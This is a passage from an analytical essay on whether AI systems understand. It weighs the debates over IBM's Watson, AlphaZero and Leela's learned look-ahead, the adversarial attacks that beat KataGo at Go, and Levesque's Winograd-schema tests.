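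Chomsky's comparison of Watson to a steamroller suggests an argument he did not spell out. A steamroller flattens a road better than any person because it is heavier, and nobody concludes that it has learned anything about road building. On this argument, Watson beat its opponents because it had more computing power, so its win is no evidence of understanding.

Watson's parallel processors mainly made it faster, and its answers improved through years of testing one component after another, so the premise that computing power explains its success does not fit the record.

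Chomsky's remark is more convincing as a complaint about science than as an explanation of Watson's win. IBM's team was not trying to find out how people understand language. Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, told Scientific American that the team paid little attention to the human brain because it had a deadline and expected that decoding human thought would take decades. He did find parallels with human thinking, such as Watson never being sure of its answer, but he thought they arose because people and the machine were tackling similar problems. A machine built like this may teach linguists very little, whether or not it won by force.

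### Fish on context

Stanley Fish, a law professor and literary critic, wrote in the New York Times on 21 February 2011 that Watson's win was a "wholly formal achievement that involves no knowledge" (quoted in The Scientist's *Speaking of Science*). His argument, taken from Hubert Dreyfus's 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, was that a computer "is not in a situation" (quoted in The Gift Outright's *What Computers Can't Do*, 2011). On this view, people learn what a remark is about and which facts bear on it by growing up inside a way of life, while a computer has to put such a world together piece by piece. Fish concluded that Watson handles symbols without knowing anything. He blamed the hype on others, not on IBM's researchers, who he noted had carefully avoided claiming that Watson simulated human thought (quoted in Big Think's *Watson Really a Fool*).

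Watson was "formal", as every program is, but whether it had "no knowledge" depends on what counts as knowledge. Although it plainly did not know what it is to be born, it had Thoreau's year of birth and used it to reject him as the answer to a clue about a tax collector in 1594. An encyclopedia also contains knowledge in the sense of stored facts, but it cannot apply them.

Fish's stronger argument is about context. When Jennings conceded the match, he adapted a line from *The Simpsons*, welcoming "our new robot overlords". Language Log's *Could Watson parse a snowclone?* (2011), by the linguist Ben Zimmer, used the joke to question the claim that Watson understood language. A snowclone is a stock phrase whose words people swap to suit the occasion. A viewer who laughed knew the original line, saw that Jennings was losing to a computer, and recognised that he was pretending to surrender.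 No clue on the quiz board required a player to combine these things.

### Frequency and relevance

Many of Fish's readers pointed out that AI had changed since 1972. Dreyfus had attacked programs that followed handwritten rules, while Watson learned from examples. Fish invited Dreyfus to reply. In *Watson Still Can’t Think*, Dreyfus and Sean Kelly, then chair of philosophy at Harvard, conceded that the old arguments no longer had much force. They called Watson's handling of puns, slang and oblique allusions impressive.

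Their new argument began with the Toronto answer, which Watson gave under "U.S. Cities" because its training led it to treat category names as weak evidence about the type of answer. A person sees at once that a mismatch with the category is unimportant when the answer is the Erie Canal but decisive when it is Toronto. Watson, they wrote, only measures statistical frequencies, and "Past frequency is simply no guide to relevance." They argued that people recognise what is relevant because things matter to them, and that since nothing matters to a computer, it has no sense of relevance and therefore barely any intelligence. They quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, who said the trouble with computers is that "they just don't give a damn".

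The claim that frequency is no guide to relevance is too strong. Watson's weights came entirely from what had worked on past clues, and they worked well on most of the clues it attempted. Even the exception behind the Toronto answer follows a pattern. Category names matter most when the clue has no word for the type of answer, and a program could learn that from old clues too. But there is no end to such distinctions, and only experiments can show whether a statistical system can learn enough of them.

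A course page from the University of North Carolina discusses a report that Watson answered "Kosher" to the question "What do grasshoppers eat?" The words are associated because people can eat certain grasshoppers as kosher food, but the question was about what grasshoppers eat. The page's author suspected that Watson had the information that only people keep kosher but did not realise that it was important here. Unlike the weight of a category name, this fact would be needed for hardly any other question.

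Kelly and Dreyfus also tied relevance to caring, but the evidence here does not support them. If IBM had corrected how Watson treated categories, Watson would have answered Chicago without caring any more than before. Jennings cared a great deal and still named the wrong decade for the Oreo. Caring may well explain why people notice what they do, but that does not mean a machine must care to pick out the relevant fact, at least in a quiz. Kelly and Dreyfus anticipated this objection, remarking that a game fixes in advance the one thing that could matter, which is winning. Their argument therefore applies more to open-ended life than to *Jeopardy!*, and Watson's record can neither confirm nor refute it there.

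Kelly and Dreyfus disagreed with Searle about whether having a body matters. Searle thought that a camera and legs would not give a program understanding. Kelly and Dreyfus saw Rodney Brooks's robots, which deal with their surroundings directly instead of consulting an internal description of them, as a possible step in the right direction. But they added that this work was irrelevant to Watson, which had no useful contact with the world.

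### What Jennings saw

Kelly and Dreyfus quoted in support Jennings, who had called it an illusion that Watson was doing what a very good player does. He said it was doing something different that looked the same on the surface, and added, "And every so often you see the cracks." Hardesty reported that Boris Katz of MIT likewise thought Watson's blunders showed it was incapable of anything like human cognition.

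But Jennings also gave the other side some support. In *Ken Jennings on Watson, IBM*, he wrote that Watson's techniques "sounded just like mine". Watson picked out key words, searched its memory for associations, checked the best ones against the category, the kind of answer, the time and the place, and buzzed if its confidence was high enough. A person does all this instantly and intuitively, but Jennings felt convinced that his brain was doing "more or less the same thing".

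Both remarks can be true, one about the outline of the process and the other about its details. Any person or machine that answers quiz clues has to find possible answers and weigh them, so the outlines will be similar. Mistakes are better evidence about the details than Jennings's own account, because McDermott's point about grandmasters also applies to quiz champions, and Jennings could not observe how his memory produced a name. The opposite mistakes he and Watson made on the "Computer Keys" clue are a small sample, but they support the remark about cracks.

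### Kurzweil's defence

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil took the opposite view to Chomsky. Goertzel (2011), in *Watson*, quotes his essay on the match. Kurzweil conceded that search engines already did things no person could do, but held that computers had been unable to handle the "subtlety and complexity of language". He argued that people can handle it because they think in hierarchies, combining symbols into an idea, giving that idea its own symbol, and using that symbol in a larger idea. Kurzweil wrote that this ability had set human beings apart until Watson.

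IBM's own experiments suggest that a system can answer *Jeopardy!* clues without hierarchical thinking, so Watson's success does not by itself show that it had any. The scorer that compared grammatical structures added very little to the full system's accuracy. Parsing helped Watson in other ways, but much of its success came from methods that ignore grammatical structure.

Kurzweil made a better argument in 2012, in a question-and-answer text for his book *How to Create a Mind*. Critics had said that Watson lacked true understanding because it worked by statistical probabilities. He answered that people resolve ambiguities in much the same way, by considering how likely each reading of a phrase is. He argued that one could also describe the chemical concentrations and connection patterns in the brain's cortex as "statistical information", so if statistics rule out understanding, the human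 brain doesn't understand anything either.

If brains weigh likelihoods and people understand, then a system can be statistical and still understand. This defeats the inference from "statistical" to "does not understand", much as McDermott's reply about Deep Blue defeated the inference from blind steps. The argument does not depend on Kurzweil's own theory, in which the cortex consists of about 300 million pattern recognisers that signal probabilities to one another. But some statistical systems may understand while others do not, and a program that ranks pages by shared words is also statistical. Searle would not have accepted that any system understands just by running a program. He had considered a program that imitates every neuron of a Chinese speaker, and compared it to a man opening and closing valves in a set of water pipes. He thought the pipes would reproduce the pattern of the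 brain's activity but not its power to produce meaning.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had written that systems like Watson were brittle, could not generalise, and often gave nonsensical answers outside their specific areas. Kurzweil also replied to him, arguing that people have the same faults and that an area which includes all of Wikipedia is hardly narrow. Although Watson's subjects were very broad, its task was narrow, because it returned only short factual answers and needed adapting to do its best even on the plainer TREC questions.

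Kurzweil himself acknowledged a limit in *How to Make a Mind* (Kurzweil, 2013), a later extract from the book. If asked for the five main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*, he wrote, a modified Watson could find documents that discuss them but could not work them out from the novel alone. He rated Watson's language skills somewhat below those of an educated person and thought it won because it combined them with perfect recall of an enormous amount of text, which is largely an explanation by scale. Kurzweil, the most enthusiastic defender of Watson's understanding, and the critics who called it a search engine therefore gave similar accounts of why it won. They disagreed about whether its modest language skill should be called understanding.

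### If more hardware was enough

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who hopes to build machines with general intelligence, took a position in between. He thought Watson was much closer to a supercharged search engine than to the prototype of a robot overlord. He wrote that it simply matched the text of a question against masses of possible answer text. Human intelligence also involves abstract thought without words, practical habits, mental imagery and new ideas that owe little to anything heard or read. Yet he felt excitement and some pride while watching, and expected Watson's technology to play a part when machines with human-level ability arrived.

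The word "simply" understates the work, as Wolfram's test of ordinary search engines had shown. But Goertzel's list of missing abilities is fair, and accepting it does not require a definition of understanding. He was also confident that within ten years Watson's successors would play as well as Watson did, without its stupid mistakes.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Discover's *A Supercomputer Wins Jeopardy* that Watson would not have humanlike intelligence even if IBM scaled it up.

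The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) argued that if Watson had become possible only because of faster hardware, this was "great news for the prospects of AI". He was replying to a reader of his blog, who had argued that nobody could have built Watson ten years earlier because its hardware could perform 80 trillion calculations a second, against 4.9 trillion for the fastest supercomputer of November 2000. If the reader was right, it would suggest that computers had failed at natural language because they lacked speed and memory, and not because we don't know how the brain is organised, as many people suspected. That would be encouraging because speed and memory keep growing, while nobody can predict when a fundamental discovery will be made.

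The argument is valid, but its premise holds only in part. By the reader's figures, the machine of 2000 was about 16 times slower, so it might have run the finished Watson in about 50 seconds a clue. That is too slow for television but fast enough to show that the methods work. It would have been harder in 2000 to supply the processor time for IBM's thousands of experiments, and Wikipedia, which did not yet exist. Aaronson's own list of ingredients included data from the Internet and "lots of cleverness and money". The argument also assumes that Watson had dealt with the hard part of language, and a sceptic can answer that the quiz allowed IBM to avoid it.

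Aaronson did not think the news was dramatic. He joked that he had cut his estimate of the time until machines far surpass people from 5,000 years to 4,000.

Another reader objected that such machines only play back the recorded thoughts of the people who wrote their algorithms. Block had made a similar complaint about his lookup table. Aaronson answered that the line between playback and invention is not sharp, because one could say that people execute algorithms that evolution gave them. The complaint fits Block's table much better than Watson, whose programmers had never seen the clues it answered on television. Aaronson then asked how many steps as large as the one from chess to *Jeopardy!* remained before the Turing test, and suggested it might be 100 or 1,000. Machines have since passed versions of that test after far fewer than 100 such steps.

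### What Ferrucci claimed

Ferrucci, who led the project, claimed less for Watson than Kurzweil did. Asked whether his group had tried to model human cognition, he said "Absolutely not", according to IT Jungle's *To Think Or Not To Think* (2014). They had tried to make a machine that could win at *Jeopardy!*. He told Discover much the same in 2011.

After the match, a PBS viewer asked Ferrucci whether Watson could work out for itself that all men are mortal. Ferrucci said that by reading a great deal of text it could arrive at statistical generalisations such as "people earn degrees at schools", and that it could make simple deductions from a hierarchy of categories. For more complex inferences it relied on concepts and rules that people had written by hand, and he said the real challenge was to learn these automatically. He expected "how" and "why" questions to be harder still when the answer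 required deeper thinking than finding an existing explanation.

Ferrucci then worked on what Watson lacked. He left IBM, joined the investment firm Bridgewater Associates in 2013, and founded the company Elemental Cognition in 2015. Singularity Weblog's *Former IBM Watson Team Leader David Ferrucci on AI and Elemental Cognition* describes its subject as "deep natural language understanding", with learning methods that produce models people can inspect.

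In a 2019 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, David Ferrucci distinguished two kinds of intelligence. The first is the ability to learn a pattern from past data and predict the right answer. He counted this as real intelligence even if nobody can say how the system does it, but said that a person who is always right and can never explain why strikes us as a savant or an alien. The second is the kind people recognise in one another, which requires a system to give its reasons so that others can follow them, judge them and take responsibility for the decision. He called understanding in this sense "ultimately a social concept".

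By that standard Watson did poorly. It could show the passages that supported an answer, but the confidence that made it buzz came from hundreds of weighted scores that no contestant would recognise as reasons. Ferrucci admitted a weakness in the standard, that a convincing explanation may be wrong. The standard also excludes a good deal of human skill, because experts often cannot explain how they recognise a pattern.

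In Life Stories' *David Ferrucci, Computer Scientist* (2024), Ferrucci called Watson the most advanced system of its time for answering questions on any subject, but said that people had talked about it "as something more than it was". He wanted AI systems to keep language, logic and knowledge separate, so that a user can trace a conclusion to its sources, and he said that large language models mix the three. His company sells an alternative that uses language models for conversation and formal logic for exact reasoning, so he has a commercial interest in criticizing its competitors. But he was already modest about Watson in 2011, when IBM had good reason to want large claims.

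### Words and evidence

Some of these disputes are about the word "understanding". Kurzweil said Watson understood documents less well than a person does, and Chomsky said it understood nothing, but they did not predict different answers to any clue. Fish's claim that Watson had "no knowledge" is also compatible with the ordinary remark that Watson knew when Thoreau was born, once each speaker says what they mean by knowledge.

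Searle thought that "understanding" literally applies to a person reading English and literally does not apply to an adding machine, whatever anyone decides to call it. He may be right that there is a fact of the matter. But by his own description, the answers from his Chinese room are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, so accuracy on a quiz, however hard, could not show which side is right. A theory of how brains produce meaning might one day help settle the question.

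Kelly and Dreyfus's argument differs in that part of it implies a prediction. If past frequency is no guide to relevance, a statistical system should keep making mistakes like Watson's answer "Toronto" however much it learns. A tester could write pairs of similar-looking clues, with the category name decisive in one and only background in the other, and include facts needed as rarely as the one about kosher food. If a system that had learned only from examples reliably handled new pairs, that would refute the prediction, but it would not affect their claim that nothing matters to the machine.

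Mitchell and Aaronson disagreed, at least in emphasis, about what additional scale could do. Later researchers could test this by building much larger systems. But Mitchell was talking about Watson's design, so success with a different design would support Aaronson's optimism about hardware without proving her wrong.

Jennings suspected, and Kurzweil partly assumed, that people answer quiz clues as Watson did. Psychologists could test this by giving the same clues to many players and to the machine and comparing their wrong answers. Experiments could also address Ferrucci's demand for reasons. If a system's stated reason for an answer is a certain fact, a tester can change that fact and see whether the answer changes.

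## Go and chess programs that learn their own judgement

Deep Blue's makers could write down roughly what makes a chess position good, such as a safe king or a rook on an open file. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and compete for territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, Go is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. Programmers therefore had no good evaluation function, and the tree of possible moves was far too large to search without one.

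AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned its judgement from examples. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one.

### How the networks guide the search

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a tree search. One network gave each legal move in a position a probability, so that the search could concentrate on the most likely moves. It had learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. The other network estimated which side would win from a given position, as an evaluation function does. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games.

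In 2017 the same laboratory extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, AlphaZero, which uses a single network both to propose moves and to judge positions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by running many short simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows a line of play, preferring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the program has not yet tried often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average for every move that led there. When its time is up, AlphaZero plays the move it tried most often.

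The network starts with random numbers, so its outputs are useless at first. AlphaZero plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. Training then moves the network's score for each position closer to the actual result of the game, and its move probabilities closer to the proportions in which the search tried each move. Because the search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, the network improves by learning to predict the search's choices without searching. The next search then starts from better predictions.

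After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time. In a match of 100 games at a minute a move, the fully trained version won 28 and drew the other 72. It had no opening book or stored endings, but during training it discovered for itself the twelve openings that people play most often.

### Fewer positions, more work on each

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Deep Blue averaged 126 million in 1997, about 1,600 times as many as AlphaZero, yet AlphaZero played far better chess.

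People who believe that such programs understand their games see this drop in the number of positions searched as strong evidence. Newell and Simon held that intelligence keeps search under control. If so, a player who needs to examine fewer positions must know more about which ones matter. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach". People still do better by this measure, since they examine far fewer than AlphaZero's 80,000 positions a second, at least consciously.

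*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a tournament game between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Leela was losing but set up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side cannot break into. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave itself a score that normally means a certain win, and its score stayed high for more than 100 moves. The paper's largest network, without search, rated the position a probable draw and gave 93 per cent probability to the only move that held it.

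Monroe and Chalmers also altered a position, which is a better test than a single impressive answer. In another game, Leela trapped an enemy rook by advancing a pawn. The network gave that advance a probability of 37 per cent, more than any other move. When they removed the one white pawn that made the trap work, the probability fell to about 5 per cent. A network that only associated such advances with such positions would probably have changed its answer less. However, they chose these positions to show the network at its best, so the examples show that it can make such judgements but not how often it does.

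Sceptics answer that the computation moved into training. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play 44 million games of chess in nine hours, which would have taken one chip about five years. Counting positions also understates the computation done during a game. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, AlphaZero's network needs about 1.8 billion arithmetic operations to assess one position. Assessing 80,000 positions a second therefore takes about 140 trillion operations a second, compared with the 80 trillion that Aaronson's reader attributed to all of Watson's hardware.

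The sceptics are right about the amount of computation, so AlphaZero's victory is no evidence that a machine can play well with little of it. But moving computation into training changes what the computation produces. Deep Blue's search evaluated one position, and the program had to start almost afresh at the next. AlphaZero's training produced 27.6 million parameters that help it in positions it has never encountered. It trained on nearly three billion examples, about a hundred for each parameter, so it could not have stored them all as a list. To do well, the network had to find regularities that many positions share, whether these amount to a grasp of chess or to a large stock of crude associations.

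### The Bitter Lesson and a reply

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the method of learning from rewards that AlphaZero uses), drew a general lesson from chess, Go and other fields. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that "leverage computation" had in the end beaten all others by a wide margin. He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. With a fixed amount of computing power, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, much more computing power becomes available, and the methods that can use it, which Sutton identified as search and learning, overtake the others.

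AlphaZero fits this pattern well. Its designers left out the hand-written evaluation, the opening book and the special pruning rules that chess programmers had refined for decades, and the same program learned three games. Stockfish has since changed too, and version 16 scores positions with a small neural network (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*).

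The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. According to *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), a blog post about the exchange, Brooks argued that search and learning succeeded only because people chose clever designs for them, so none of Sutton's examples relied on search and learning alone.

The details of these programs support Brooks's point. Silver and colleagues explained that Go suits the convolutional network AlphaGo used, which applies the same small pattern detectors all over the board. Go's rules are the same everywhere and concern neighbouring points. Chess suits this kind of network less well because a queen can cross the board in one move.

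Monroe and Chalmers measured how much such choices help in chess. They gave their network a flexible way to represent how squares are related, so that it could learn to link the squares along a bishop's diagonal as easily as adjacent ones. In small networks, this raised the share of correctly predicted moves by 1.8 percentage points over a simpler scheme, slightly more than they would expect from doubling the network's size. Their largest network matched the puzzle score of Ruoss and colleagues' network and played slightly stronger chess, with about a thirtieth of the computation per move.

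This makes scale an incomplete explanation of any particular success, but it does not refute Sutton, whose claim concerns the long run. Monroe and Chalmers themselves trained their largest network on 500 million games. Sutton's essay leaves open whether these programs understand their games. He contrasted knowledge that people build in with knowledge that machines acquire through computation, and a machine that came to understand chess through enormous computation would be a good example of his lesson.

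### Strong chess without search

If training puts judgement into a network, the network should still play well without searching. To test this, Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances after every legal move in every position, spending a twentieth of a second on each. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

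The largest version, with 270 million parameters, earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues consider grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this strength, because the network solved 95 per cent of their test puzzles and only 1.3 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions appeared in the training data.

Its rating against other programs was only 2299. The researchers suspected that people and programs on the site have ratings on different scales, and that programs punish occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games. Once it was winning easily, many moves had nearly the same top estimate, and it switched between plans because it had no memory of earlier ones. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the network's five best moves all looked certain to win. The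 rating against people therefore includes a little help from a program that searches.

The table gives results from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs. The ratings use the Elo system, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should take about 91 per cent of the points. The networks listed as playing alone pick the move that leads to the position they rate highest.

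| Player | Search while playing | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's network alone | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela's network alone | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, a twentieth of a second per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela with 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

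A search of only 400 simulations, which AlphaZero could run in five milliseconds, raised each network's rating by more than 400 points. Learned judgement has therefore replaced most, but not all, of the search that Deep Blue needed.

Ruoss and colleagues concluded that large transformers can approximate complex algorithms and are more than "mere" statistical pattern recognisers. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. It shows that the network can often predict what a search would find. The network could do this either by working out future moves internally or by recognising a large number of patterns in the present position, and its playing strength alone does not show which.

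### Future moves inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's neural network for signs of look-ahead. They removed the search and studied only the part of the network that proposes moves. The network has a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for information about a future move in the numbers for the squares involved in that move.

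"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight by moving it to the square g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. A player who does not see the rook move has little reason to give up the knight. If Leela's network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

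To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing one piece, that altered Leela's answer but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela's network on the original board and replaced its activity on a single square with the activity from the altered board. In the tenth of the network's 15 layers, a swap on the landing square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) cut the probability of the right answer from 50 per cent to 13 per cent on average. Swaps on nearly all the other squares had much less effect.

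The researchers also traced how information moves through Leela's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information from one position to another. One of its 360 heads often carried information from the later move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million, was enough to cut the right move's probability from, for example, 50 per cent to 18. Other heads followed the movements of particular pieces. When the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where a rook would land, so that the network could not work out what the rook would do there, its answers usually got much worse.

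Finally, they trained a probe to read from Leela's network the best move two turns ahead, meaning the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. It predicted the landing square correctly in 92 per cent of the puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random numbers, so the information came from Leela's training, not from the probe.

The swaps and the cut connection are stronger evidence than the probe because they changed the network's answers. Together, the results are good evidence that Leela's network does some look-ahead. It grasps structure in the sense that it represents a consequence and uses it to choose a move. The evidence comes only from difficult puzzles that Leela solved. Jenner and colleagues did not claim that the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and they did not test whether it compares different lines of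 play.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of future moves in a chess network as far as the seventh half-move. This counts the move the network is choosing as the first, so the seventh is the player's fourth move. The traces grew weaker with distance, and the probe could barely read the seventh. The same attention head carried information back from the third, fifth and seventh half-moves, which suggests a general procedure rather than a separate one for each distance.

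To test whether the network compares lines of play, Cruz found 609 puzzles where it was almost evenly divided between two good lines. Disturbing the network's activity on a square that mattered only later in one line often made it favour the other line. One would expect this if the network weighs the consequences of both lines.

Deep Blue looked about 12 half-moves ahead along every line it could not rule out, while Leela's network, in a single pass, follows one or two lines for perhaps seven. Cruz also found that the network's behaviour depended heavily on the type of position, with some heads responding mainly to approaching checkmates. He wrote that he could not say whether he was seeing true planning or "sophisticated pattern matching". His caution is reasonable, but the network could be doing both. McDermott argued that any explanation of intelligence must end in unintelligent steps.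 In such a network, planning could consist of patterns that chain together over several moves in the right order and affect which move it chooses.

### Right moves that the network drops

Leela's look-ahead does not always decide its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek passed the activity at each layer of the network through the final step that turns activity into moves, to see which move the network would have played had it stopped at that layer.

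Often a middle layer had the solution but the final output did not. Using almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and nearly half ended in a forced checkmate. In about two-thirds of them, the network played a quiet move instead.

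The look-ahead seemed to be working in these puzzles. Cutting the same connection had similar though smaller effects, and a probe identified the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's estimate of its winning chances was also higher after the right move than after the move it played.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers add a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong when a sacrifice wins. They found that the later layers favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. They then calculated, from ordinary positions, how the network's activity changes as it gives more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activity the other way. This technique, called steering, recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, while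 steering in random directions helped much less.

The steering results don't quite prove that safe habits override a finished solution. On a separate set of 10,000 general puzzles, the same steering towards aggression raised the share solved from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent, but the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most such puzzles reward aggression, so steering towards it will help even where there was no hidden solution. The evidence for an override is better in puzzles that an earlier layer had already solved, and both effects may be at work.

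The researchers also checked whether Leela's training would have rewarded the wrong moves in the forgotten puzzles. They ran the search that produces its training targets on these positions. On average, 93 per cent of the simulations went to the right move, so training on the puzzles would have rewarded the solution. The network probably never trained on these positions and applied a habit from ordinary games.

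These results show that a wrong answer is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems. A tester who saw only Leela's final moves would conclude that it had missed a checkmate in two, even though part of the network had found it. The results also count against simply saying that the network "plays by look-ahead", because its moves come from a mixture of look-ahead and learned habits, and in some positions the habits override the look-ahead.

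### The trick that beats KataGo

The most serious evidence against understanding in these programs comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by a version of AlphaZero's method and plays far better than any person. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it searched for that opponent's weaknesses rather than learning to play Go well. Its training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's.

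The attacker first exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and trained a new attacker. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, while the attacker surrounded the ring from outside. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo usually estimated its winning chances at above 99 per cent until shortly before the attacker captured the whole ring, often until one move before.

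The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to beat the best human players. It won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour a move on good home equipment. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the attacking program's games. Without computer help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would hardly ever lose to anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other superhuman programs.

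KataGo's developers tried to correct the weakness. From December 2022, a small share of the games that KataGo played against itself began from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47 per cent of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One was nine rounds of training in which the attacker and KataGo took turns to improve. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the weakness came from processing the board in small patches.

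| Version of KataGo or its replacement | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| No defence, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on examples of the trick, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues. Each figure is for an attacker trained or adapted to beat that version, except that the first two rows use the same attacker. The defences made attacks take more computation, and each defended program handled the attackers it had trained against. But new attackers found new rings, with a different shape or a different group inside. People see only slight differences between the new rings and the old ones, and the new rings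 are no harder for them to defend against.

### What a blind spot proves

KataGo misjudges whether a surrounded group can escape capture, which is one of the first things a beginner learns to judge. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is safe that works for ordinary shapes but fails on large ones. The transformer's defeat makes the convolutional design an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training. A program that plays only against itself seldom meets an opponent who builds such rings, so nothing corrects its judgement of them.

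KataGo lacks a general idea of a safe group, but its substitute gives the same result in nearly every position in normal play. The substitute must be very good, because professionals had studied the game with KataGo since 2019 without exposing the fault. Search did not fix the fault, probably because the same network guides which lines the search examines. This is a clear limit on KataGo's understanding, in the sense of an internal grasp of structure. It also limits the weaker claim that KataGo performs reliably, which holds only against opponents who do not know the trick that lets a weak player win most games.

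KataGo's blind spot does not show that the rest of its play involves no grasp of Go. Human experts also have blind spots and make gross errors, and nobody concludes that they understand nothing. The chess champion Garry Kasparov resigned a drawn position in game 2 against Deep Blue and made a known blunder on the seventh move of game 6.

A better argument for the sceptic is that people recover from their blind spots differently. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily tell a novice how to defend against the ring. The novice will then cope with rings of other shapes, because the explanation concerns surrounded groups in general. KataGo trained on a great many examples and learned to handle those, but not the next variation. KataGo's training is more like correcting Levesque's Book A entry by entry than correcting the small table in Book B, although its corrections did spread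 to some similar positions.

The comparison with people is partly unfair, because the attackers trained for the equivalent of thousands of days on a single graphics processor against a fixed copy of KataGo, and nobody can do that to a human player. Someone who could play a grandmaster thousands of times, wiping the grandmaster's memory after every game, might find tricks that look just as foolish. A person who loses to a ring once will be suspicious of the next one, but KataGo plays every game with the same network. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the defending program update itself as attackers learn, but did not test this.

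## Winograd schemas and reading tests

Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's blind spot by searching for positions where its substitute for a rule of Go failed. Researchers have similarly written language questions that a program should get wrong if it relies on association. Hector Levesque, who devised the two adding books, designed the best-known set, the Winograd Schema Challenge, because he thought programs could answer ordinary questions through trickery instead of reasoning.

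### Crocodiles in a steeplechase

In his 2013 lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, a horse race over hedges. Hardly anyone has considered this before, but most people can work out that the answer is no, because crocodiles have short legs and could not jump the hedges.

A program can also answer no when asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase, even if it knows nothing about legs or hedges. It searches its texts for a crocodile that ran one, finds none, and assumes that anything the texts don't mention does not exist. Levesque called this a cheap trick, and his complaint covered systems such as Watson that answer from large stores of text. The same trick gives the answer no for a gazelle, which could probably clear the hedges, so a tester can expose the program by asking about both animals.

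### How one word flips the answer

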